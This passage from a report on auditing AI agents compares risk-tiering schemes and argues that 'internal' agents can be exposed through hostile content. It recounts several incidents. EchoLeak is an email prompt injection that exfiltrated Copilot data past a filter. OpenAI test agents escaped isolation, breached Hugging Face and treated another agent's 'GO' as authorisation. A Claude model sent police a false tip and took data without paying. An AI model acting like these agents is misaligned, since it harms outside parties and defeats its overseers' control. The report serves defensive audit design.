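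Accenture also ranks agents by autonomy, from those that follow step-by-step instructions to those that work while the user observes, but it doesn't include this ranking in the entry requirements for each tier. An unsupervised agent in the finance department could go into production with a B, while a bot that tells customers the opening hours would need an A. However, Accenture calls its security grading "risk-based", so a B may be harder to earn for the finance agent.

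There are sensible reasons to require less of internal agents. Employees log in under their own names, and an employer can discipline anyone who misuses the agent. A few hundred employees will include fewer fraudsters than the general public. Staff also know the business, so a payroll clerk may notice a wrong tax code that a customer would accept. If the agent gives a bad answer, the company can write to everyone who saw it. Accenture also wants a process that works for thousands of agents, and a full adversarial test of each would be expensive.

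These reasons hold as long as any trouble starts with a user and stays inside the company.

### Three questions about exposure

An auditor can replace the single label with three questions:

1. Who can instruct the agent?
2. Whose content does it read?
3. What can its actions reach?

The answers can differ. Suppose the shop also runs a public bot that gives opening hours and an internal agent that orders stock.

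| Agent | Who can instruct it | Whose content it reads | What its actions can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening-hours bot (public) | Anyone | The shop's own web pages | The person asking |
| Refund agent (public) | Anyone who calls or writes | Callers' messages and customer records | Customers' cards and the shop's money |
| Search agent (internal) | Staff | Company files and outsiders' e-mail | Staff, and outside servers if its chat window loads images |
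| Purchasing agent (internal) | The shop's buyers | Suppliers' quotations and invoices | Suppliers' order systems and the shop's money |

An internal purchasing agent could do far more damage than a public bot that gives out opening hours. A dishonest supplier could put an instruction in an invoice, and the agent might follow it and order 4,000 lamps from that supplier. Under a rule based only on who uses an agent, the purchasing agent would still get the lighter audit.

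The label "internal" describes only who can instruct an agent, and it is sometimes inaccurate. At a large employer, the people treated as staff may include contractors, former employees who left recently and anyone who has stolen a password. Employees can also be better placed than strangers to misuse an agent. For example, an employee who wants to know what a colleague earns probably knows the colleague's job title, the name of the salary file and when the pay review took place.

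Internal agents receive outside content by many routes besides e-mail. A recruitment agent, for example, reads CVs written by strangers who want a particular result. Support tickets, calendar invitations and web pages raise the same problem.

To determine what actions an agent can take, the auditor has to check what the network and the agent's accounts allow, because the vendor may know only what it intended the agent to do. Submitting a web form counts as an action, even if the vendor says the agent "browses".

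### EchoLeak

Employees use the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot to ask questions about their company's e-mail and documents, so it closely resembles the search agent. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that let an outsider extract internal data by sending one e-mail. The sender needed no account, and Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call the flaw "zero-click" because no employee had to click on anything. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, pointed out that it is another example of the three-condition danger.

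Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack.

An auditor who relied on the internal label would have seen an assistant that only employees could question, and would probably have skipped two tests: sending hostile e-mail to an employee's inbox from outside, and checking whether the assistant's answers could carry data out of the company.

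Those tests might not have found EchoLeak either. Microsoft already had a filter for injected instructions, and the attack got past it and then past other defences. The filter might have stopped a routine batch of hostile e-mails, which would have falsely reassured everyone. The auditor would learn more by also running the test with the filter off, to see whether the remaining defences prevent a data leak.

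EchoLeak also shows that one product can count as both internal and public-facing. Microsoft sells Copilot to customers, and the companies that buy it use it as an internal tool. Under tiers like Accenture's, the seller would need a Grade A and the buyer could accept a B, although both would face the same e-mail attack.

### OpenAI's evaluation and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents had no outside users, and OpenAI intended to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical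 report. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

In this case, OpenAI left out safeguards because the agents were internal. They ran without the standing instructions, automatic review of actions and safety filters that protect its customers. OpenAI also used monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble on most of its internal coding agents, but not on this evaluation. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In another test after the event, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they ran with the production instructions and surrounding software.

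OpenAI switched off the filters to measure what the models could do at full strength. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only observes and raises alarms doesn't limit what a model can do. An auditor who dropped the monitoring requirement because the agents had no customers would have made the same mistake as OpenAI.

Testing the isolation would have been less useful. OpenAI had tested it already, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about.

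The incident also weakens the argument that a company can easily correct its own agents. In late May, an OpenAI team saw some of the agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, both of which were forbidden. After an alert on 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that it did not need to stop. OpenAI took the affected internal service offline on 5 July and resumed the evaluations two days later. The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect it until after Hugging Face announced a breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

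OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but the people in charge of the response did not understand the messages between agents. The agents also acted too fast for a weekly log review to be useful. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds, according to a summary by the industry group AAIF.

The list of who could instruct the agents was also wrong, because it left out other agents. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board that the agents had improvised, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. An auditor who asked for the names of the agents' users would have received a list of OpenAI employees.

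This is an extreme case. Few agents have instructions to break into software, and no vendor would submit a research evaluation for a certificate.

### The false police tip

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model submitted the form, claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

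Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the false homicide tip that a Claude model sent to Philadelphia police with other cases in which the company's models submitted sensitive forms when they should not have. Nobody had attacked the model, and Anthropic believes it was only producing example content. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they did not rule out submitting forms.

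An auditor who assumed that an internal test did not involve the public would have skipped the question of what the agent could send to other people's websites. A list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because anyone writing a ban has to think of everything in advance. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) draws a similar lesson from the tip and argues that approval should apply to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls.

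The auditor would probably also have failed to ask how anyone would notice a mistake. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police learned of it in October. They called the delay "unacceptable". Mistakes by a public-facing agent are easier to notice because customers complain about them. The police could not complain about this agent because they had never heard of it, and nothing on the form showed that a machine had filled it in.

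The same report includes a case from everyday work. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, a model obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee. The user was a known employee with an honest purpose, so a check on users would have found nothing wrong.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not report how many incidents there were or in what share of runs they occurred, so it is hard to say how common such cases are. Anthropic considered them serious enough to cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked.

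### What internal use does make safer

The internal label is still meaningful. An agent that only staff can consult won't give dangerous medical advice to a member of the public or talk to a lonely teenager. If it gives a wrong answer about the returns policy, the answer reaches an employee who can look the policy up and will probably hear about the mistake from a colleague. Auditors of public-facing agents spend a good deal of effort on these kinds of harm.

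Internal agents also face fewer hostile attempts from their users, so attacks have fewer chances to succeed. People who attack through e-mail usually can't see how the agent responded, which makes it harder for them to adjust their next attempt. A dishonest caller can hear why the refund agent turned her down and change her story, but someone who plants an instruction in the search agent's archive may never learn whether an employee asked a question that led the agent to it. This protection is weaker for widely sold products such as Copilot, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it.

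Defenders of a lighter audit can also cite Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts for serious incidents. The search found four incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four occurred in cybersecurity exercises that had instructed the model to attack something and that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where its released safeguards would add protection.

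Finding only four cases in 481 million transcripts is reassuring about break-ins by agents doing ordinary office work. It is less reassuring about smaller lapses, because Anthropic searched for cases at least as serious as those four, and the police tip did not meet that threshold. Many of the transcripts also came from agents that could not reach the internet. Only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for Anthropic to review them more closely.

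Agents can also misbehave when no one is attacking them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their own users' intentions. METR drew 24 of them from public documents and believes most of those happened in real use. The collection can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and only those public cases that were described in enough detail. But knowing and trusting the users would not have prevented these cases.

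Companies often run internal agents with fewer safeguards than public-facing ones, so the two may differ in more than their setting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

### Which requirements can depend on the label

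The label can safely decide a requirement only if that requirement exists to protect or restrain the people who use the agent directly.

| Requirement | Can it be lighter for an internal agent? | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | Yes | The agent does not write to outsiders |
| Tests for harmful advice to the public | Yes | Staff do not pass its answers on to customers |
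| Hostile tests by direct users | Partly | How many people can log in, and what they could gain |
| Data access according to each user's role | No | What a junior employee can get the agent to reveal |
| Tests with hostile content | No | Whether anything it reads comes from outside |
| Limits on tools and outgoing connections | No | What its accounts and network allow |
| Monitoring, records and authority to stop the agent | No | How long a mistake would go unnoticed |

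The condition on harmful advice is easy to miss. Suppose the shop gives its telephone staff an internal agent that drafts answers about allergies to the materials in its furniture. If they read the drafts to callers, the agent is advising the public through employees who may be too tired to catch its mistakes. The auditor should then test the advice as strictly as if callers had asked the agent directly.

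Role-based access may even need a stricter test for an internal agent than for a public-facing one. The search agent has to show a disciplinary file to the head of HR and hide it from nearly everyone else, which is harder to get right than refusing every request for another customer's records, as the refund agent can.

Some internal agents do not need the full test even where the table has a "no". An agent that reads nothing from outside does not need to be tested with hostile e-mails, but the auditor should grant that exemption after checking the agent's sources, not because only staff use it. Similarly, if the network blocks all outgoing connections, a short check that the block works can replace the full test of connection limits.

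Records deserve more weight than they get in Accenture's tiers, under which an internal agent can reach production without a full audit trail. According to Rijo, Anthropic found most of its cases by reviewing past transcripts. Without a transcript, the police would have had an anonymous tip in a spam folder, and nobody would have connected it to an AI.

An audit scheme could keep a single internal tier by limiting it to agents whose users, sources and effects are all inside the company. An agent that answers questions from the staff handbook would qualify if only HR can edit the handbook and the agent has no outside connection. It would no longer qualify if HR let it read the department's inbox, which could contain messages from outside the company.

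## Turning an agent's profile into a level of scrutiny

An agent's capability profile describes its inputs, outputs, tools, data and exposure. Most schemes reduce this profile to a tier, one of a few levels of scrutiny. The tier can be badly wrong even when assessors agree on the profile, because one rule for combining the factors can put an agent in the lowest tier while another puts the same agent in the highest.

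### Scoring the two agents

Suppose a scheme scores four factors from 0 to 3 on this scale:

| Score | Modality | Tools | Data | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Text only | Read only | Public | Staff use it |
| 1 | Images | Sends information out, or makes changes that are easy to undo | Routine internal files | Staff and contractors use it |
| 2 | Voice | Capped payments, or changes that are hard to undo | Customers' records | Registered customers use it |
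| 3 | Code | Uncapped payments, or code run on live systems | Personnel files, legal advice or passwords | Anyone can use it |

The refund agent gets 2, 2, 2 and 3. The search agent's vendor reports that the agent is text-only, has no write tools and has no users outside the company, so the search agent gets 0, 0, 3 and 0.

With four levels of scrutiny, the scheme could add the scores, so that 0–3 points means Level I, 4–6 Level II, 7–9 Level III and 10–12 Level IV. It could instead use only the highest score, so that 0 means Level I and 3 means Level IV.

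| Agent | Sum (out of 12) | Level by sum | Highest score | Level by highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 9 | III | 3 | IV |
| Search agent | 3 | I | 3 | IV |

The search agent ranks among the safest in the scheme by total score but among the most dangerous by highest score.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scale, which measures exposure only by who uses the agent. If the assessor also counts outsiders whose e-mail the agent reads, the agent's exposure score rises to 3. If its chat window can load outside images, its tools score rises to 1. With both changes, the sum is 7, which moves the agent from Level I to Level III, while its highest score is still 3. Understated answers therefore affect the sum more in this case, but the highest-score rule would fail just as badly if the vendor understated the factor that sets the highest score.

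### Adding up the points

Canada's federal government uses a sum. Its departments must complete a questionnaire before they put an automated decision system into service. The current version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 16 | 55 |
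| Impact on people, the economy and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy safeguards. If *R* is the risk score and *M* the mitigation score, the final score is:

- *R*, if *M* is below 80% of its maximum (fewer than 62 points)
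- 0.85 × *R*, if *M* is 80% or more

A final score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I, 26–50% Level II, 51–75% Level III and 76–100% Level IV.

The level determines how much outside scrutiny the system gets. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires expert review from Level II upwards. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* let systems at Levels I and II make decisions without a person, but required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A department's deputy head had to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, had to approve a Level IV system. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive in June 2025 and added more detailed questions to the questionnaire.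 Some duties apply at every level, including getting legal advice, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge decisions.

A sum has the advantage of using every answer, and a small change in one answer usually changes the total only slightly. It also distinguishes between systems that a cruder rule would group together.

However, low scores in some areas can offset very high scores in others. Suppose a system scored the maximum for type of decision and for impact, the two areas that deal most directly with harm, and nothing elsewhere. Its 60 points out of 169 (36%) would put it at Level II, which the government defines as "moderate impact", about 26 points short of Level III. This case is extreme, because a real system with such severe effects would almost certainly use personal data and score points for that. But the search agent has the same kind of profile, with one very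 high factor and three low ones.

The total also doesn't show which concerns produced it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system used in employment insurance show a risk score of 30 under an earlier version of the questionnaire. That score put the system at Level I, with no peer review. The 30 points might come from many minor concerns or a few serious ones, so a reader has to read the published answers to find out which.

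Canada requires a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. Copying this rule in a scheme for agents would be unwise, because on risk questions it treats an unknown as safe. A shop that bought its refund agent from a vendor and knew nothing about the model would get a lower score than a shop that had investigated and found problems. An audit scheme should give unknown risks the highest score until the vendor provides an answer.

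The deduction for mitigation can also lower a system's level. A system with a risk score of 140, or 83% of the maximum, would be at Level IV. Good mitigation answers would reduce the score to 119, or 70%, and the system would drop to Level III. Under the older directive, the deputy head could then approve it without going to the Treasury Board. Safeguards reduce risk, but the department takes the deduction before an outsider has tested them. If the search agent's vendor says it has a filter for hostile e-mail, that is a reason to test the filter.

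### Going by the highest factor

The United States government uses the highest factor for its ordinary information systems. Radack (2004), in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, explains the method for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote the standard. An agency considers three kinds of failure: a loss of confidentiality (someone sees information they shouldn't), of integrity (someone improperly changes or destroys it) and of availability (people can't use it when they need it). It rates the possible harm from each:

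- **Low:** limited harm, such as a minor financial loss. The agency can still do its main work, though noticeably less well.
- **Moderate:** serious harm, such as a significant financial loss or significant injury to people, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries.
- **High:** severe or catastrophic harm, such as a major financial loss, deaths or life-threatening injuries, or the agency becoming unable to do one of its main jobs.

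The agency rates each type of information in the system separately, then takes the highest rating for each kind of failure. In Radack's example, a purchasing system holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. It also holds routine administrative information, rated low for all three. The whole system therefore gets the same ratings as the contract information.

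A companion standard, FIPS 200, reduces these three ratings to one tier by taking the highest again:

tier = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The purchasing system is therefore moderate-impact. A single "high" rating would make it high-impact, according to NIST's glossary entry for *high-impact system*.

This rule suits the search agent, because a folder of legal advice determines the rating of the whole archive, even if most of the other files are harmless. It also gives the company an incentive to move the folder somewhere the agent can't read. Radack adds that password files always need as much protection as the most sensitive user information in the system, which is appropriate for an agent that can find the company's bank login.

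But the rule ignores how many factors are high, so an agent that scored 3 on all four factors in the example would get the same level as the search agent. It can also be far too strict. The shop's public bot for opening hours scores 0 for modality, tools and data, but 3 for exposure because anyone can use it. Its highest score puts it at Level IV with the refund agent.

FIPS 199 avoids this because all three of its factors measure harm. A severe loss of confidentiality is bad enough by itself to justify strict controls. Exposure makes harm more likely but causes none on its own, and modality is similar. A scheme that sets scrutiny by the highest factor should apply that rule only to factors that measure possible harm, and use exposure to decide how rigorously to test.

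The rule also becomes less useful as a scheme adds factors. Four factors with four possible scores each give 4^4 = 256 profiles. The table shows how many fall at each level.

| Level | By sum | By highest score |
|---|---|---|
| I | 35 | 1 |
| II | 115 | 15 |
| III | 91 | 65 |
| IV | 15 | 175 |

The highest-score rule puts 68% of the possible profiles at Level IV, while summing the scores puts only 6% there. With ten factors, the highest-score rule would put 94% at Level IV. These percentages are not forecasts, because real agents are not spread evenly over the possible profiles. Still, a scheme that applied the highest-score rule to many factors would treat nearly every agent alike.

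Neither rule detects dangerous combinations. An agent that scores 0, 2, 2 and 2 has the same sum as one that scores 0, 3, 3 and 0, and the highest-score rule ranks the second agent higher. But if the second agent reads nothing from outsiders, only the first has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data and the power to act. A scheme could fix this by moving any agent with all three to the top level, whatever its scores.

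### A base score raised by the agent's traits

Security teams already score individual software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has adapted this method to agents in its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It published version 0.8 jointly with AIUC-1 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

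The method starts with the flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to ten traits of the agent:

1. acting without human approval
2. powerful tools
3. control through ordinary language
4. decisions based on its surroundings
5. unpredictable behaviour
6. reasoning that outsiders can't trace
7. memory
8. changing identities or permissions
9. work with other agents
10. the ability to modify itself

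Each trait scores 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present. If *B* is the CVSS score and *F* the sum of the ten traits, then:

uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

final score = (*B* + uplift) × *M*

*T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it (the default) and 0.5 if nobody has. *M* is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. Scores below 4 are low, those from 4 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7 to 8.9 are high, and those of 9 or more are critical.

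For example, OWASP considers a fault that leaves gaps in the logs of several agents running in parallel. Its CVSS score is 5.3 and the traits add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 4.7 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 2.96. With no safeguards, the final score is 8.3, which raises the flaw from medium to high severity.

The two example agents show how traits alone can change the result. Suppose both have a flaw with a CVSS score of 5, and both score 0.5 for each of surroundings, unpredictability, traceability and memory. The refund agent also scores 1 for acting without approval, 0.5 for its restricted payment tool and 1 for letting ordinary language trigger payments, for a total of 4.5. The search agent's only other score is 0.5 for using language to retrieve information, which brings its total to 2.5. With the default value of *T* and no safeguards, the flaw scores 7.2 (high) in the refund agent and 6.2 (medium)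 in the search agent.

None of the ten traits measures how sensitive the data is. Sensitivity is counted only through the CVSS score, which includes the harm from a loss of confidentiality. A real flaw in the search agent could easily start at 8 or 9, but an assessor who looked only at the traits would not see why. Read-only tools also score 0, although an agent can leak data through a tool that only opens web pages.

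The final score depends heavily on *M*. OWASP works through ten examples without safeguards. Their CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands, but by final score seven are critical and three are high. With strong safeguards, all ten would be medium. No flaw with strong safeguards can be worse than medium, because *M* is then 0.67, which reduces even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7. OWASP calls the value of 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

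This makes sense for deciding which flaw to fix first, as OWASP intended, because a team should spend its time on flaws that no safeguard already contains. Using it to decide how thoroughly to audit an agent would be circular. OWASP counts safeguards as strong only if someone has validated them under real conditions, so the assessor would need the audit's results to decide how much auditing to do. A scheme that borrowed the formula should leave *M* at 1, OWASP's default, when it sets the level of scrutiny.

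OWASP warns that its scores give only an order, so the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. It therefore advises against averaging scores or ranking flaws within a band. The same objection applies to the system's sum of ten traits and to the four-factor sum for the example agents. Adding treats the step from text to images as equal to the step from customers' records to passwords, which nobody has shown to be true.

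The score's breakdown is probably more useful than its total. If a minor flaw scores high mainly because of the agent's traits, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by removing tools or shortening its memory, rather than concentrating on the flaw. The vendor couldn't learn this from a tier alone.

### A legal list of purposes

The European Union's AI Act sets the level of scrutiny by category, without calculating a score. It treats an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, border control and the courts. AI in certain regulated products is also high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, has postponed the duties for the listed purposes to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

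A system on the AI Act's high-risk list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), a guide to the Act. It qualifies if it meets at least one of several conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work that a person has already finished, or looking for patterns in past decisions without replacing a person's judgement.

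A single exemption takes a system out of the high-risk group here, whereas under FIPS 200 one high rating is enough to put it in the top tier. An agent that only renames job applicants' files and puts them in folders might qualify as procedural, but it would still read documents from strangers and could follow an instruction hidden in a CV.

The refund agent is probably not on the list, since refunding vases and sofas is not a listed purpose. The search agent isn't either, as long as its vendor sells it as a tool for finding documents. An agent that ranks job applicants could be high-risk even if it had no write tools and only two users. The list is useful here because a scheme based on tools and data would rate such an agent too low, even though it can treat thousands of people unfairly without leaking a file or making a payment.

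A list is also predictable, because a vendor can look up the purpose instead of arguing over whether the data deserves a 2 or a 3. But the result depends on the intended purpose, and agents are often general enough to be used for other purposes. The head of HR could ask the search agent which ten people to make redundant, without any change to the software or its permissions. An auditor would notice this only by looking at how staff use the agent.

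### Judgement without a formula

Singapore's guidance on agentic AI leaves the weighing to the organisation. The June 2026 version, as LatticeFlow summarises it, defines risk as likelihood multiplied by impact and lists factors to consider:

- how well the field tolerates errors
- access to sensitive data
- access to external systems
- the scope of the agent's actions and whether anyone can reverse them
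- its level of autonomy
- the complexity of the task
- the involvement of outside suppliers
- the complexity of the system

The summary gives no scale or cut-offs, so the multiplication is a way of thinking about risk, and two careful assessors could reach different results. Using it as a literal formula for the example scores would be unwise. The search agent has three zeros, so the product of its four factors would be zero, even though an agent with no write tools could still cause harm if it has access to sensitive files.

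Likelihood is also hard to estimate when an attacker is involved. A shop can count how often the refund agent misreads an order number and expect a similar rate next month, but past counts of hostile e-mails aren't a reliable guide because one successful attack may lead the attacker to send hundreds more.

Unlike the other methods, the Singapore guidance asks organisations to weigh risk against benefit before they build an agent, and to consider whether a fixed workflow would be better. If the shop's rules for refunds are simple, ordinary software could approve them from a web form, and nobody would have to audit how an agent responds to a persuasive caller. A tier can't inform that decision because it is assigned after the vendor has built the agent. The guidance also tells organisations to formally accept the risk that remains, so a named person has to defend a judgement that a formula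 would otherwise make.

### A certificate that caps autonomy

A scheme can respond to a risky profile by limiting what the agent may do alone, instead of demanding more proof. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose "autonomy certificates" for this purpose. They distinguish five levels according to the user's role:

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
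| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone and the user can only watch or switch it off |

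A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent never exceeds the stated level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to repeat the process, though more quickly for a minor change.

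Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from what they call agency, meaning roughly the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator might run all day without supervision and harm nobody, while a more powerful one might ask its user for approval before every step. This distinction usefully corrects schemes that treat autonomy as a simple consequence of capability, because a vendor can design a capable agent to have less autonomy.

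An agent's level could guide what an audit tests as well as how long it takes. Feng and colleagues suggest examining long-term planning more closely for agents at Levels 4 and 5. At Levels 2 and 3, developers could focus on whether the agent asks for help at the right moments.

One proposed way to measure autonomy is to run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually increase a user's involvement until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that succeeds alone is at Level 5. However, a lower level may reflect incompetence rather than restraint. An incompetent agent that acts without asking could receive a lower level than a competent one, even though nothing stops it from acting. A tester would also need to check whether the agent waits when approval doesn't come.

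Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which is a problem for public-facing agents. The refund agent's user is the caller, and a dishonest caller will approve her own refund. Approval is therefore a safeguard only if it comes from the shop.

A low level of autonomy doesn't protect against leaks either. Feng and colleagues consider the "copilot" metaphor apt for Level 1, and give Microsoft Copilot as an example of a product it applies to. Yet the EchoLeak attack got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. A cap on autonomy would therefore protect the refund agent more than the search agent, provided that the shop's staff give the approvals.

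### Switching requirements on and off

A scheme can tie each requirement directly to the facts that make it necessary, as AIUC-1 does with its capability labels, instead of using an overall score. The table does this for the two agents, with conditions based on data and exposure as well as capability.

| Requirement | Condition that switches it on | Refund agent | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
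| Test of payment limits | It can move money | On | Off |
| Tests of spoken attacks | It accepts voice | On | Off |
| Check of the caller's identity | It gives outsiders access to personal records | On | Off |
| Test of access by staff role | Employees have different rights to its data | Off | On |
| Test with hostile e-mail | It reads e-mail from outside | Off | On |
| Check for data leaving through the chat window | It reads private data and displays links or images | Depends on its chat window | Depends on its chat window |

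The search agent no longer has to be rated "low" or "high". It skips the payment test, which would be pointless, but is still tested with the hostile e-mail. The last row also shows that a switch can depend on a combination of facts, which a sum or a highest score can't represent.

American national security systems provide an older precedent for keeping the factors separate. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), an instruction from the committee that sets security rules for those systems, adopts the three ratings in FIPS 199 but rejects the final step of reducing them to one. It links each control to confidentiality, integrity, availability or some combination of them, so a system rated high for confidentiality and low for availability gets strict secrecy controls without the most expensive backup arrangements. Because each of the three ratings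 has three levels, there are 27 possible combinations instead of three tiers. CNSS says this makes the initial selection of controls more specific and reduces the need to adjust it later.

The instruction also puts the controls that matter only to systems with personal data into a separate set, called an overlay. The agency's senior privacy official, or someone that official appoints, must approve the decision on whether a system needs the overlay. This is a good model for agent audits, because a wrong answer about a system can remove a whole test. If the search agent's vendor answers "no" to the question about outside e-mail, the auditors won't send the hostile test e-mail. Someone other than the vendor should confirm every answer that removes an important requirement.

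CNSS also states the assumptions behind its standard sets of controls, including that insider threats exist and that skilled attackers may already be inside. If an assumption doesn't hold for a system, the organisation has to revisit its choice of controls. A scheme for agents could likewise state, for instance, that its basic set assumes no memory between conversations and no sub-agents. An assessor who found memory or sub-agents would then know the basic set was not enough.

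Switches make certificates harder to compare. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 different checklists, and a buyer comparing six vendors will not want to read six checklists. A tier is much easier to put in a contract, though "Level I" would have badly misled a buyer who relied on it for the search agent. Switches also leave out decisions about the whole audit that need a single answer, such as how many outside experts take part and who must approve the agent. Canada's levels cover these decisions.

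It is probably better to let switches choose the requirements and to use a tier only for these general decisions. A mistake in the tier would then no longer remove the hostile e-mail test, so the rule for setting the tier could be fairly crude. It could take the higher of the scores for tools and data, the two factors that measure possible harm, and move up one level if outsiders can instruct the agent or send it content. The refund agent would go from Level III to Level IV. The search agent would already be at Level IV because of its data, and the bot for opening hours would be at Level II. A certificate could print all four scores beside the level, so that a buyer could see that the search agent is at Level IV because of its data.

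## How much evidence, from whom, and how long it stays valid

Both example agents are at Level IV, but the scheme still has to define what evidence that level requires. One vendor might submit a hostile test that its own engineers ran last week, while another might submit a policy document that an outside firm reviewed two years ago. The test is stronger and more recent evidence, but the review is more independent. A scheme therefore needs separate scales for the strength of the evidence, the independence of the people who produce or check it, and its age.

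### From a declaration to production logs

The shop could support its rule that refunds go only to the card that paid for the order with five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the shop provides | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A statement that the rule exists | Nobody has looked |
| Document | A dated refund policy with a named owner | The software may not follow the policy |
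| Configuration record | An export from the live payment software with the rule switched on | The rule may mishandle some cases, such as expired cards |
| Test | Results of an assessor's attempts to send refunds to other cards | The assessor may not think of the trick that works |
| Production logs | Three months of refunds, each matched to the card that paid | Perhaps nobody tried to cheat in those months |

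The first four rows run fairly clearly from weaker to stronger evidence, but tests and logs show different things. Logs come from the live system, with its real settings and customers, while a test may run on a copy. However, a log with no failures may only mean that the customers were honest. A scheme should require both tests and logs if the agent can do serious harm.

AIUC similarly recommends that financial institutions show both how they designed a control and whether it worked in the deployed system. Its own standard varies the strength of evidence by requirement. Six of the 51 requirements call for outside testing at least every three months, covering hostile inputs (B001), harmful answers (C010), off-topic answers (C011), risks the company defined itself (C012), invented answers (D002) and tool calls (D004). Much of the rest relies on documents, settings and records. In *What to Make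 of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains, where documents alone can satisfy some requirements.

### Raising the proof without changing the product

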